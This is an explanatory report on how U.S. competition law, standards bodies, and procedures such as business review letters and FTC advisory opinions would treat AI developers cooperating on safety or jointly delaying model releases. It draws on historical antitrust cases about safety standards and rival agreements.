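# How competition regulators and standards bodies could approve safety cooperation among AI developers

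## What competition law forbids and what standards bodies do

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, bars rival companies from agreeing to compete less. It applies to developers of artificial intelligence (AI) as it does to other companies, and it has no general exception for agreements that serve safety. Leading AI developers have asked to be allowed to make such agreements. Some of them also plan a private standards body, an organisation that writes technical rules for an industry.

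Suppose three frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the current highest level of capability, test their next models before release. Each finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in widely used software with little human help. The three would like to act together to delay release for three months while software makers repair the flaws.

A company that waits alone may gain little, because its customers can buy a rival's model in the meantime and the dangerous capability reaches the public anyway. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, conceding that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. Economists call this a collective-action problem. All three companies may prefer that everyone waits, yet each has a reason to go ahead whatever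 it expects of the others, because doing so wins customers from rivals that wait and avoids losing its own to rivals that don't. Even a well-intentioned developer can conclude that the world is safer with it in the lead if it thinks itself more careful than its rivals. In 2023 an open letter with tens of thousands of signatures asked AI laboratories to pause training for six months, and none did. The strength of this pressure depends on how much customers and courts punish a careless release, and researchers use formal models of AI races to study it.

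One solution is for each company to promise to wait if the others do, with some way of checking. Cartels work the same way, in that their members agree to supply less and, because each is tempted to cheat, watch one another and punish defectors. As Felstead points out, the features that would make a pause hold (commitment, notice to rivals, verification, and consequences for defecting) would also prove to a court that an agreement existed.

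### How American courts judge an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal statute of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, that would cover most business contracts. The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act prohibits only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws.

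A plaintiff must first prove an agreement, which the Federal Judicial Center's *Antitrust Law*, a guide for federal judges, defines as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A court may infer that commitment from how the companies dealt with each other, even if they signed nothing. Parallel conduct without such an understanding is lawful. If one developer announces a delay, and two others read the announcement and separately decide to do the same, they have not broken Section 1.

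It is hard to tell from outside whether companies have agreed to act alike or did so independently, so judges look for further signs of agreement. One is conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone and makes sense only if its rivals join in. Holding back a finished and profitable model fits that description. Communicating through a third party gives companies little protection. In a case that the Federal Judicial Center describes, the retailer Toys "R" Us assured each toy maker that the others would also restrict sales to discount clubs, and a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the toy makers had agreed among themselves. An auditor or a standards body that passed similar assurances between AI developers could end up in the retailer's position.

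Once there is an agreement, the court has to choose a test. Under the per se rule, it condemns some agreements without hearing their justification. These include price fixing and, ordinarily, output restrictions, in which competitors agree to produce, develop or release less, or later. Under the rule of reason, which is the default, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. To choose between the two tests, a judge takes a limited look at whether the arrangement would almost always reduce competition and output, or whether it plausibly makes the market work better. Lawyers call a restraint "naked" when no new product or productive joint activity comes with it. A promise to release nothing before June looks naked on its own, but less so as part of a joint programme to test and repair the models, though a court might not agree.

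Under the rule of reason the case then proceeds in steps:

1. The plaintiff shows substantial harm to competition, for instance higher prices, lower output or worse quality.
2. The companies show a benefit to competition.
3. The plaintiff may answer that they could have had the benefit with a much milder restraint.

The companies do not have to choose the least restrictive rules possible. Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling*, a law firm's note on a 2021 case about college athletes, explains that the plaintiff must show that the rules are "patently and inexplicably stricter than is necessary". If both harm and benefit remain after these steps, the court weighs them against each other.

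Safety agreements have difficulty with the second step because the benefit has to be a benefit *to competition*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston* records that, in the same 2021 case, the Court noted that it has consistently refused to exempt restraints merely because they "serve uniquely important social objectives". Courts have also rejected the argument that competition itself is the danger, most famously when engineers made it about competitive bidding. A developer can still argue that safety is a form of quality, and that its customers get a better model by waiting. That argument works best for harms to customers. It works less well for harms to outsiders, such as an attack on a hospital that never bought the model, and these are the harms that worry people most about frontier AI.

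Lawyers disagree about how competition law would treat safety cooperation. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction, but he would not rely on that. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, includes one who objects to any weighing of lost competition against safety because it is beyond "the remit and expertise of the agencies". Another expects ordinary rule-of-reason analysis to cope with legitimate cooperation. The second view seems right for most joint research, but it is much less reassuring about an agreed delay, which a court may condemn without applying the rule of reason.

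### Who can bring a case

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules. The Antitrust Division can bring civil suits, and only it can bring criminal charges. A convicted company can be fined up to $100 million, or more if the gains or losses were large enough, and an individual can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The FTC notes that prosecutors typically bring criminal charges only for clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC acts under its own statute, which bans "unfair methods of competition", including everything the Sherman Act forbids. It can settle with a company through a consent order, bring a case before its own administrative judge, or in some circumstances go straight to federal court.

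Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, a state attorney general can also sue on behalf of the state's residents and recover treble damages (three times the proven loss). Injured companies and individuals can sue for treble damages too, and they bring most antitrust suits, according to the FTC. If a three-month delay cost a million subscribers ten dollars each, the developers would owe them $30 million. In September 2026, subscribers sued four developers over an alleged pact to slow down. The subscribers do not object to each company slowing down by its own choice, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

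Outside the United States, the European Commission and national authorities enforce the European Union's ban on agreements that restrict competition. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces a similar ban in the United Kingdom.

### Standards bodies, self-regulators and testing institutes

A standards body brings together the companies that will use a standard, and often academics, officials and the companies' customers. Members usually pay dues and send experts to a committee, which drafts a text, circulates it for comment, answers the objections and votes. Most such bodies aim for consensus, meaning general agreement rather than unanimity. The committee must have dealt seriously with the objections, and no important group may still oppose the text on a substantial point. A participant who thinks the committee broke its own procedure can appeal to a separate panel. After the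 standard is published, a laboratory or auditor, often from a different organisation, checks products against it and certifies them. Companies adopt the standard voluntarily, or because a law or a customer's contract refers to it.

Standards bodies' procedures serve a legal purpose as well as a technical one, because a standard is an agreement among rivals about what they will sell. *Cooperative Standard Setting*, a legal guide, divides the usual complaints into collusion (the standard helps rivals coordinate) and exclusion (it shuts somebody out). Courts generally apply the rule of reason when a standard has some potential to help consumers. The FTC says exclusion is a problem only when an association's members have a significant presence in the market and outsiders struggle to compete without what the association provides. Those conditions would be easy to meet with so few frontier developers.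 Open membership, voting rules that stop one bloc from dominating, and a working appeals process make an exclusion claim harder to win.

How competition law treats the three developers' standard depends largely on what it contains. It might describe how to test for the hacking capability and which safeguards a model needs before release, so that each company could release as soon as its own model passed. If it instead barred every member from releasing before June, it would be an output restriction, even if the members called it a standard.

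Unlike a standards body, a self-regulatory organisation enforces the rules it makes for its industry, usually under a public regulator. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) offers two American examples for AI to follow: the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, overseen by the federal energy regulator. A government testing institute examines AI models and reports what they can do. Britain set up its own, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Such an institute can give a regulator evidence from its tests, but a test result does not make an agreement between rivals lawful.

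### From shared test methods to a joint pause

Cooperation on safety covers much more than delay. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists six forms without ranking them. The legal tests suggest a rough order, based on how directly each form limits what a company sells and when. The table divides pauses into two types because their design matters.

| Form of cooperation, lowest legal risk first | What raises the risk |
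|---|---|
| Sharing test methods and safety research | Little, while each company makes its own commercial decisions |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | A report can reveal an unreleased model or its timetable |
| Testing each other's models | Access to unreleased models reveals still more |
| Pooling computing power for safety work | Rivals share costs and can see each other's capacity |
| Writing common standards | The standard may bind members or shut out others |
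| Pausing when a shared auditor gives the signal | One company's failed test stops another company's product |
| Agreeing directly to pause | The agreement is an output restriction in form |

The middle of this order is debatable. A voluntary standard for reporting test results is about as safe as sharing the methods, while a compulsory one that fixes when members may release belongs near the bottom of the table. Information sharing can also move down, depending on what is shared. Sharing a planned launch date is riskier than sharing a technical description of a flaw, because in a market with few sellers judges are quicker to suspect that rivals exchange commercial information in order to coordinate. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already on the market, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason.

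The two kinds of pause at the bottom are more alike than they seem. With a shared auditor, each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The developers have no contract with one another, just as the toy makers had none. Felstead considers this arrangement more defensible than a direct agreement, but adds that the cross-commitments still work like a joint restraint.

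### Four decisions that someone has to make

Any system for approving the three-month delay has to assign four decisions, and the same body need not make them all.

Someone must decide whether the danger is real. The developers know their models best, but they would also benefit from an excuse to compete less. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey recalls "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards on the pretext of safety. Competition agencies are more independent, but they employ mostly lawyers and economists and have few people who could judge whether a model can break into a power grid. A testing institute is better placed to judge such dangers.

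Competition authorities also have long practice in judging whether a restraint is wider than it needs to be. If the companies ask for six months, three might be enough, or they might switch off the hacking capability and release the rest of the model. In one case, the FTC challenged an association of skating coaches whose code stopped members from soliciting each other's pupils. The association gave up the broad ban but could still limit solicitation where skaters' safety might justify it, such as during a lesson.

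The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion, but neither stops a state attorney general or a subscriber from suing. An antitrust exemption, a statute that takes defined conduct outside antitrust liability, could stop such suits. Participants in the 2026 debate often call this a waiver. Whoever drafts one has to specify which companies it covers, whether it extends to the auditor, and whether it bars every suit or only reduces the damages.

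Finally, someone has to supervise the arrangement while it runs. The supervisor needs access to the companies' records, to see whether talks about safety have turned into talks about prices. It also needs the power to end the delay early, because the software makers may finish their repairs in five weeks, or a fourth developer may arrive with a model that passes the tests on the first day.

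## Safety agreements and private standards in the American courts, 1961 to 1988

Between 1961 and 1988, American courts dealt with five disputes over agreements or exclusions that companies defended on safety grounds. The disputes involved gas burners, car exhausts, engineers' fees, boiler parts and electrical piping. These cases are still the best guide to how a judge would treat three AI developers that agree to hold back their models for three months, or a standards body that decides which models are safe enough to sell.

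### Standards that shut out a rival

Radiant Burners, a company in Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association, whose members included gas utilities and rival burner makers, tested burners in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice but never got the seal. It sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Radiant Burners, Inc v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961) summarises its complaint. Radiant alleged that the tests had no objective standards, that its competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than burners with the seal. The utilities also refused to supply gas to any Radiant burner, so householders had no reason to buy one.

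Two lower courts dismissed the case before trial. The appeals court saw no harm to the public, because the complaint did not show that sales of gas burners had fallen or that Radiant's burner was better overall. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Sherman Act forbids a conspiracy to deny gas to a rival's customers, whatever the merits of the burner. The justices decided only that Radiant could continue its suit, not that the tests were unfair.

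The refusal to supply gas caused most of the harm, since householders could have ignored the seal alone. An AI standards body would create a similar problem if it certified models and the companies that rent out computing power then agreed to turn away uncertified ones, especially since some of those companies train frontier models themselves. A modern court would probably consider their reasons. *Antitrust and AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp 2026) describes the Supreme Court of the 1960s as so suspicious of private safety standards that it came close to a per se rule against them, whereas courts now apply the rule of reason to genuine standard-setting. Even so, a joint refusal to supply something that a rival cannot do without is a dangerous way to enforce a standard.

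The next standards case began with a letter about the boiler code published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit with over 90,000 members. By the time of the case, 46 states had adopted the code. A boiler that runs low on water can explode, so the code called for a device that cuts off the fuel when the water drops to the lowest visible point on the gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a newcomer, sold one with a built-in time delay, and in early 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, the Brooklyn Union Gas Company.

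McDonnell & Miller had a vice president, John James, on the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) recounts what followed:

1. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. They worded it to get the answer no.
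2. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it to ASME, where a staff member passed it to Hardin in the ordinary way.
3. Hardin wrote the answer to his own question. He treated it as an "unofficial communication", which meant that he did not have to show it to the rest of the subcommittee.
4. The staff member signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on ASME's stationery.

According to the reply, a device with a time delay gave no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. But a device placed higher up could wait and still cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME sent Hydrolevel a correction in 1972, but customers stayed wary. An internal inquiry later cleared everyone at ASME without discovering that James had helped to write the original question. He revealed this himself when he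 testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Before the trial, Hydrolevel sold its assets for salvage value, keeping only the lawsuit.

ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Supreme Court still held it liable under the principle of apparent authority, which makes an organisation answerable for its agents when outsiders have reason to think they speak for it. The majority reasoned that only ASME could supervise all its committees, and that if liability depended on its approval, it would have a reason to avoid learning what they did. Chief Justice Burger accepted the result on the narrower ground that ASME had never disowned the conduct. Justice Powell, one of three dissenters, pointed out that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed the whole society to treble damages.

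An AI standards body would face the same danger, perhaps in a worse form, because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. If a committee chairman employed by one developer wrote to a hospital that a newcomer's safeguards did not meet the standard, the body could owe treble damages. It could protect itself by having someone from an unconnected organisation check every interpretation, and by keeping members away from questions about their employers' rivals. Conflicts of interest will remain, but engineers do not treat them as disqualifying. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) defends taking part when a committee balances the interested parties equally and its members disclose their interests and work in good faith to produce a fair document. Powell's objection still has some force, because AI standards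 will need quick interpretations, and a body that fears ruinous damages over each one will be slow to give them.

The majority also noted that nobody in the case was challenging a good-faith interpretation of the code "reasonably supported by health or safety considerations". It did not rule on such interpretations, but the remark suggests that an honest safety judgement might protect a standards body even when a rival loses business over it.

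*Allied Tube* (1988) arose from a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model codes for building materials, including conduit, the piping that carries electrical wires through a building. Steel was the established material, and when a proposal would have approved plastic as well, a steel-conduit maker and its allies packed the meeting with people who would vote it down. According to Hovenkamp, the steel makers had formed a cartel inside the association and told their people to vote against plastic regardless of its merits, and the association did too little to police its decisions. The steel maker argued that because many governments turn the code into law, it had been influencing legislation, which competition law allows. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. After the association reversed itself under the threat of antitrust action, sales of plastic conduit grew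 fast, and builders use it widely today.

An AI standards body therefore has to monitor who joins as well as what members say. If any employee of a member company can vote, the developer with the most staff can win a vote by buying memberships for them. Developers also cannot assume that they are safe from antitrust liability because a legislature may later adopt their standard. The law protects a company that lobbies the legislature directly, but that protection does not automatically extend to lobbying a private committee made up partly of its competitors.

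Courts have generally upheld the standards themselves when the process was sound. Hovenkamp's leading example is *Eliason*, in which an appeals court upheld the National Sanitation Foundation's requirements for commercial refrigerators. Manufacturers could read the requirements before they put a product on the market, and states could use them to write their own safety rules. A company that challenged the standard had to show either that the foundation discriminated against it in approving products, or that the whole scheme was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Since a frontier AI standards body would probably have market power, a lawsuit against it would depend mostly on how it behaved.

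### Rivals who agree to compete less

In the 1960s the federal government encouraged carmakers to work together on devices to reduce exhaust pollution, but in 1969 the Justice Department sued them over how they had done so. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reports that the suit named General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, and accused them of "hindering and delaying" antipollution devices as far back as 1953. Under a 1955 agreement, the companies had licensed their patents on these devices to one another. The government accused them of conspiring to end competition in researching, making and installing the devices, and in buying patents from outside inventors. A carmaker gains little by inventing a better device or fitting it early if every company gets the same device at the same time.

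A grand jury spent eighteen months on the matter and returned no indictment. After eight months of negotiation the two sides settled, and a judge approved their consent decree in October 1969. The original decree stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982). The parties later agreed to a revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which contains these terms:

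- **Devices and dates.** The companies may not conspire to limit the development, manufacture, installation or sale of pollution-control devices. They may not agree to delay installation or to restrict one another's choice of dates.
- **Regulators.** They may file joint statements with regulators, but may not agree to give up filing their own.
- **Research.** They may carry out joint research if it is otherwise lawful.
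- **Disclosure.** They must send the Justice Department copies of certain agreements, such as patent licences that cover future inventions and restrictions on publicising research. If the department does nothing, it can still sue later.
- **Patents.** Anyone who asks may use the devices covered by the older patents in the 1955 pool, without paying royalties to the carmakers.

The department could also inspect the companies' records and interview their employees. The judgment was to run for five years and exempted any agreement the department had approved in writing.

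No court decided whether the carmakers had broken the law. States, counties and cities asked the judge to reject the settlement because a trial and a judgment against the companies would have helped their own claims for treble damages. He refused, observing in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970) that the government's case rested on "a novel and unadjudicated theory" and that the government might lose. The settlement brought immediate results and, in his view, most of what the government could have won at trial. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed his judgment in 1970. In 1976 an appeals court dismissed antitrust suits by 22 states and others over the same alleged conspiracy (Environmental Law Reporter, *In Re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, 1976).

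Hovenkamp cites the smog case to support his view that courts have generally not backed naked agreements to restrain innovation. The case supports that view only weakly, because it ended in a settlement without findings, which binds no later judge. It is more useful as evidence of what government lawyers object to. They let the carmakers do research together but insisted that each choose its own installation dates. Three AI developers could likewise study the hacking capability jointly and decide separately when to release. The government had encouraged the carmakers' joint work, but the Justice Department still sued.

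The carmakers were accused of withholding a safety device, while the three AI developers would be delaying something dangerous, which would make them more sympathetic. That difference disappears if their cooperation extends to safeguards. If one developer invented a better way to stop a model from helping hackers, and the group agreed that nobody would introduce it until all three were ready, that would be very close to what the Justice Department accused the carmakers of doing.

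The smog case ended in a settlement, but nine years later the Supreme Court ruled on a safety argument in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, explains that members could not quote prices early in their dealings with a client. The society admitted no commercial motive. It argued that engineers who competed on price would cut corners, leaving the public with unsafe buildings and bridges.

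In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that protecting public safety could not justify the society's ban on competitive bidding. The Court said, as Felstead quotes it, that the society's defence amounted to "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and a group of competitors could not escape that decision by arguing that their own market was an exception. The Court also rejected an argument based on freedom of speech and association.

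The Court did not need to decide whether cheap engineering is dangerous. If courts refuse to hear an argument that competition is too dangerous, AI developers cannot win with that argument by producing better evidence, such as extensive test results.

The ruling left individual engineers free not to bid competitively, as Quinn (1980) reassured fellow professionals in *The United States Supreme Court Decision*. It only stopped the society from forbidding its members to bid that way. An AI developer acting alone is likewise free to hold back a model.

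### Where a standard becomes a pause

Courts often defer to experts who write a safety standard through a fair process, as in the standards cases, but they distrust competitors who conclude that competition is unsafe, as in the engineers' case. A court could apply either approach to an AI agreement, because a standard and a pause can have the same effect on the market.

Suppose the three developers' standards body requires that a model refuse at least 99 of 100 test requests to break into a computer before anyone may buy it. One developer's model passes after two weeks and is released, while the others need three months. Some customers have to wait, but the developers still compete, and they have an extra reason to compete on safety. Hovenkamp thinks members of a standards body may agree not to deploy or use a product that the body has identified as unsafe. This rule seems to be such an agreement.

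Now suppose the committee chooses a much higher pass mark because it knows that no member can reach it before June. This standard in effect sets a release date. To distinguish it from a real safety standard, a court could look at the committee's minutes, whether independent experts supported the mark, and what happened when somebody passed early. It would also want to know whether the committee had considered a lower mark that would have prevented the same attacks.

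A fair process best answers a company like Hydrolevel or the maker of plastic conduit, which complains that a committee cheated it. It is a much weaker answer to customers who complain that all their suppliers conspired against them. If all three developers attend an open meeting, hear every objection and vote unanimously to release nothing for three months, nobody has packed the meeting or misled a rival, but the developers have still restricted output. The courts struck down the engineers' ban even though it was part of a published code of ethics.

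### Whether catastrophic risk changes the answer

Felstead bases the case for a more charitable court on the claims that AI could cause catastrophic harm and that most of it would fall on outsiders. The point about outsiders is weaker than it looks, because earlier antitrust cases also involved risks to outsiders. Most people who drive across a bridge did not hire the engineer, yet the National Society of Professional Engineers lost when it argued that price competition would endanger public health, safety and welfare. Smog also harms people who never bought the car, and the Justice Department argued that more competition over pollution controls would help.

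The scale of the harm is a stronger distinction. If a bridge falls, investigators can find the fault and other engineers can correct their designs, but a severe enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from it. A judge could also find the restraint more reasonable. The engineers banned competitive bidding on all work, risky or not, with no end date. A much narrower restraint would delay only models that failed a particular test, and only until software makers had repaired the flaws. But the narrower scope helps only if the judge is willing to weigh safety. A court can still strike down a narrow restraint if its only justification is that competition is dangerous.

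A court applying existing law would first need a reason not to condemn the three-month delay per se, such as a joint programme to test and repair the models. It would then need to find that the delay benefits competition. The argument that waiting gives customers a better product fits this example fairly well, because many customers run the vulnerable software. The argument would fit badly if the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because the buyers would be a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

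The court would also need evidence from someone without a stake in the delay. Hovenkamp objects to naked agreements because profit-maximising rivals cannot be trusted to set the level of output or innovation, and will choose much less than the public would want. An independent laboratory could confirm that the models can exploit the flaws, and software makers could say how long the repairs would take. If the developers chose three months when the repairs needed five weeks, the extra time would appear to serve their own interests.

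Hovenkamp allows that a powerful enough threat might override the courts' usual position. A Supreme Court faced with credible evidence of an imminent catastrophe might well distinguish or narrow the engineers' case. But a developer's lawyers have to advise before any court has ruled, and a wrong guess could bring years of litigation and treble damages.

Congress could remove much of that uncertainty. The engineers lost because Congress had chosen competition, but it can choose differently for a defined danger. Felstead points out that a statute requiring developers to stop work when a model crossed a specified capability threshold would largely solve the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring with one another.

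## Laws and procedures that protect cooperation between rivals, 1984 to 2015

Since 1984 Congress has given joint ventures, and later standards bodies, a more lenient antitrust test and lower damages, though not a full exemption. Companies can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC about a plan before they carry it out. These arrangements help with joint research and writing standards, but they would give little protection to three AI developers that agreed to hold back their models for three months.

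### Registering a joint venture

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 covered joint research and development. In 1993 Congress extended it to joint production and renamed it the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. Congress's findings accompanying the extension, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, suggest that companies may have wrongly believed that antitrust law hindered useful joint innovation.

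A venture that fits the Act's definition gets one protection without filing anything: a court may not condemn it per se and has to apply the rule of reason. To limit damages as well, the venture must register:

1. Within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a member notifies both the Justice Department and the FTC. The notification names the members and describes the venture's nature and objectives. If the venture will make a product, it also gives the nationality of the members and of whoever controls them.
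2. Within 30 days, one of the agencies publishes a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rest of the filing stays confidential.
3. The limit on damages takes effect when the notice appears, or after 30 days if the agencies miss the deadline.
4. If the membership changes, the venture has another 90 days to report it.

The agencies do not approve the venture. They can still investigate it, and a court can still order it to stop.

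If a customer sues and proves a loss of $100 million, the members ordinarily owe $300 million plus the customer's legal costs. If they have registered, they owe $100 million, the legal costs, and interest from the date of the injury to the date of judgment. Three years of simple interest at an assumed 4 percent a year would add $12 million, so the members would owe $112 million before legal costs, a little over a third of the ordinary amount. The same limit applies to suits by states and to claims under state antitrust laws. Members can also recover their own legal costs from a plaintiff whose suit was frivolous or in bad faith.

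The limit covers only conduct within the scope of the notification, and only suits filed after the limit takes effect. A customer who sues in the first few weeks could still recover $300 million.

The three developers could register much of their safety work. The definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of prototypes, and the exchange and analysis of research information. Joint research on how the models exploit software flaws and which safeguards stop them would fit that definition well.

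The delay itself would not be protected. Congress excluded agreements that restrict how a member markets, distributes or provides its products, with narrow exceptions such as licensing the venture's own inventions. It also excluded agreements that restrict members' production outside the venture. A joint pause in training would fall under another exclusion, for agreements that limit members' other research. Some exclusions do not apply when the venture reasonably needs the conduct. For instance, members may exchange information about costs if their research requires it. The exclusions for sales and production have no such exception, so the developers could not protect the delay by arguing that their testing programme depended on it. If the customer's $100 million loss came from the delay, the developers could owe $300 million even though they had registered the research.

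Informal contacts are also hard to register. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an article in favour of new legislation, argues that formal contracts often do not suit fast-moving AI research, which makes registration unworkable. For example, an engineer who finds a flaw in the morning and wants to warn a rival company that afternoon has no written agreement to file.

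### Standards bodies and their members

In 2004 Congress extended both protections to standards bodies through the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act. It was worried about the kind of liability that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had faced over its boiler letter. According to the findings in the U.S. Code, standards bodies do not profit from antitrust violations in their committees and have little money to defend themselves, but plaintiffs still name them as codefendants. Congress feared that these lawsuits would lead them to cut back their work.

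To qualify, a body must write voluntary standards under procedures that meet federal principles of openness, balance, due process and consensus. The findings call for consensus and a right of appeal, which are usual in standards bodies, and for these further steps:

- The body notifies everyone it knows the standard will affect, and lets them take part.
- It balances the interests on its committees so that no single group dominates.
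- It gives people ready access to essential information about proposed and final standards.

Within 90 days of starting work on a standard, the body may file its name, its principal place of business, and documents showing the nature and scope of the work. The agencies then have the same 30 days to publish a notice.

A body that three frontier developers ran for themselves would probably fail the balance requirement. It would need smaller developers, customers and independent experts on its committees, with enough votes to affect its decisions.

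The protection given to a qualifying standards body does not extend to its member companies. The statutory definition of a standards development organization excludes "the parties participating" in it. If a court finds a violation, the body pays single damages, but a company that took part and was likely to benefit directly still faces treble damages. Congress also left the legal test for participants unchanged, so a court could judge a standards body under the rule of reason but hold its members liable per se over the same standard.

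The 2004 Act covers interpreting a standard as well as writing one. If the boiler case arose today, a body in the engineers' position could therefore argue for single damages over the misleading letter, provided that it had filed under the Act. McDonnell & Miller, whose vice president helped draft the question that the letter answered, would still face treble damages.

The Act's list of exclusions is shorter for standards bodies than for joint ventures. It covers fixing prices, dividing markets, and unnecessary exchanges of commercial information, but not restrictions on output or release dates. A standards body that barred its members from releasing models before June could therefore try to claim the protection. This would do little for the developers, whom customers seeking damages would be most likely to sue.

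### Asking the Justice Department

A company that wants an answer about its own plan can ask for a business review letter. The practice began with a "railroad release", by which the Justice Department gave up the option of criminal charges. It later grew to cover mergers and then business conduct in general. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), the process runs as follows:

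1. The companies write to the head of the Antitrust Division about something they have not yet begun. They must disclose all the relevant facts and documents, including any side agreements they made orally.
2. The division may ask for more, investigate on its own, or refuse the request.
3. If it answers, it normally states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.
4. It makes the request and its reply public when it answers. The supporting papers follow within 30 days, unless the companies show good cause for keeping them secret.

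Publication would be a problem for the three developers, because their papers might explain how unreleased models break into software that nobody has fixed yet. They would have a good argument for keeping the papers secret, but the department makes the final decision.

The letter covers only the companies that joined the request, so a fourth developer that joined the agreement later could not rely on it. The division can also still sue if it changes its mind. Criminal prosecution is much less likely. According to the regulation, when companies have disclosed everything, the division has never brought criminal charges over conduct it had said it did not intend to challenge.

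Companies planning a joint venture or an exchange of information can try to speed up a business review by sending a standard package of documents with their request. The U.S. Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?* lists what the package should contain, including market shares, the ten largest customers, safeguards or restrictions on the flow of information, and any documents that discuss whether the plan is legal. The department then aims to answer within 60 to 90 days, but says this is not a deadline.

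In practice the department has been slower, taking an average of 127 days to reply from 2010 to 2019, according to *Competitor Collaborations During COVID-19* (Lent and Keskey, 2020). If the developers had to wait that long, the three months would be over before they knew whether the department objected. During the pandemic, though, the department promised to try to answer requests about public health and safety within seven days of receiving all the information it needed. It can evidently set a shorter target when it treats a problem as urgent, although an AI request might require technical knowledge that its lawyers lack.

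Companies seldom used the procedure even when it was available. Morrison Foerster's law firm note *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026) counts more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, but fewer than five requests each year from 2009 to 2019. The programme then lay dormant until the department revived it in July 2026.

### Asking the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has offered advisory opinions under formal rules since 1962. Its procedure resembles the Justice Department's, and the two agencies decide between them which will handle a request. To request an opinion, a company describes a specific plan that it has not yet started, cites the relevant law and supplies the facts. The FTC's 2011 *Guidance From the Bureau of Competition* says that some answers take weeks but that several months is more typical.

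The commissioners themselves may answer a request if it raises a new or substantial question, or one of significant public interest, but the staff write most opinions. When the commissioners answer, they promise not to act against a company that disclosed everything, relied on the opinion in good faith, and stopped the conduct when they withdrew the opinion, whereas staff opinions carry no such promise. Neither kind of opinion binds a court, another government body or a private plaintiff.

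The procedure fits frontier AI poorly. The FTC ordinarily turns down requests that it could answer only after extensive investigation or testing, and finding out whether a model can break into a hospital's network requires testing. The FTC also cannot compel outsiders to give it information. It prefers cases that are unlikely to depend on market power, but that issue would be hard to avoid with so few frontier developers. The agency generally does not let a company withdraw a request only because the company expects an unfavorable answer.

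*Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (Parisi, 2025) identifies 134 published opinions on competition, of which 119 concern health care. The other 15 date from 1984 to 2013, and two are useful guides for AI developers.

In 2013 a group of money-transfer companies wanted a shared database of agents whom members had dropped for breaking the law or company rules. The FTC's staff saw little reason to object, because a third party would run the database, participation would be voluntary, and each company would decide for itself whether to hire an agent. AI developers could set up a register of safety incidents in much the same way.

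In the 1995 opinion, the FTC rejected a proposal by a body that accredited career schools to withdraw accreditation from schools that charged too much. It cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers and did not accept that free competition over tuition was "unwise or dangerous". It also rejected a milder version that would have required expensive schools to justify their fees to students. It did allow the body to compile fee information that was already public and show it to students. A standards body that published developers' test results would be in a similar legal position, so long as it let each developer decide when to release.

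As Parisi points out, Australia gives companies a stronger reason to seek approval. Its competition authority can authorise an agreement that might restrict competition if the agreement has a net public benefit, and authorisation protects the companies from legal action. The authority consults outsiders and generally decides within six months, which is still too slow to approve a three-month delay.

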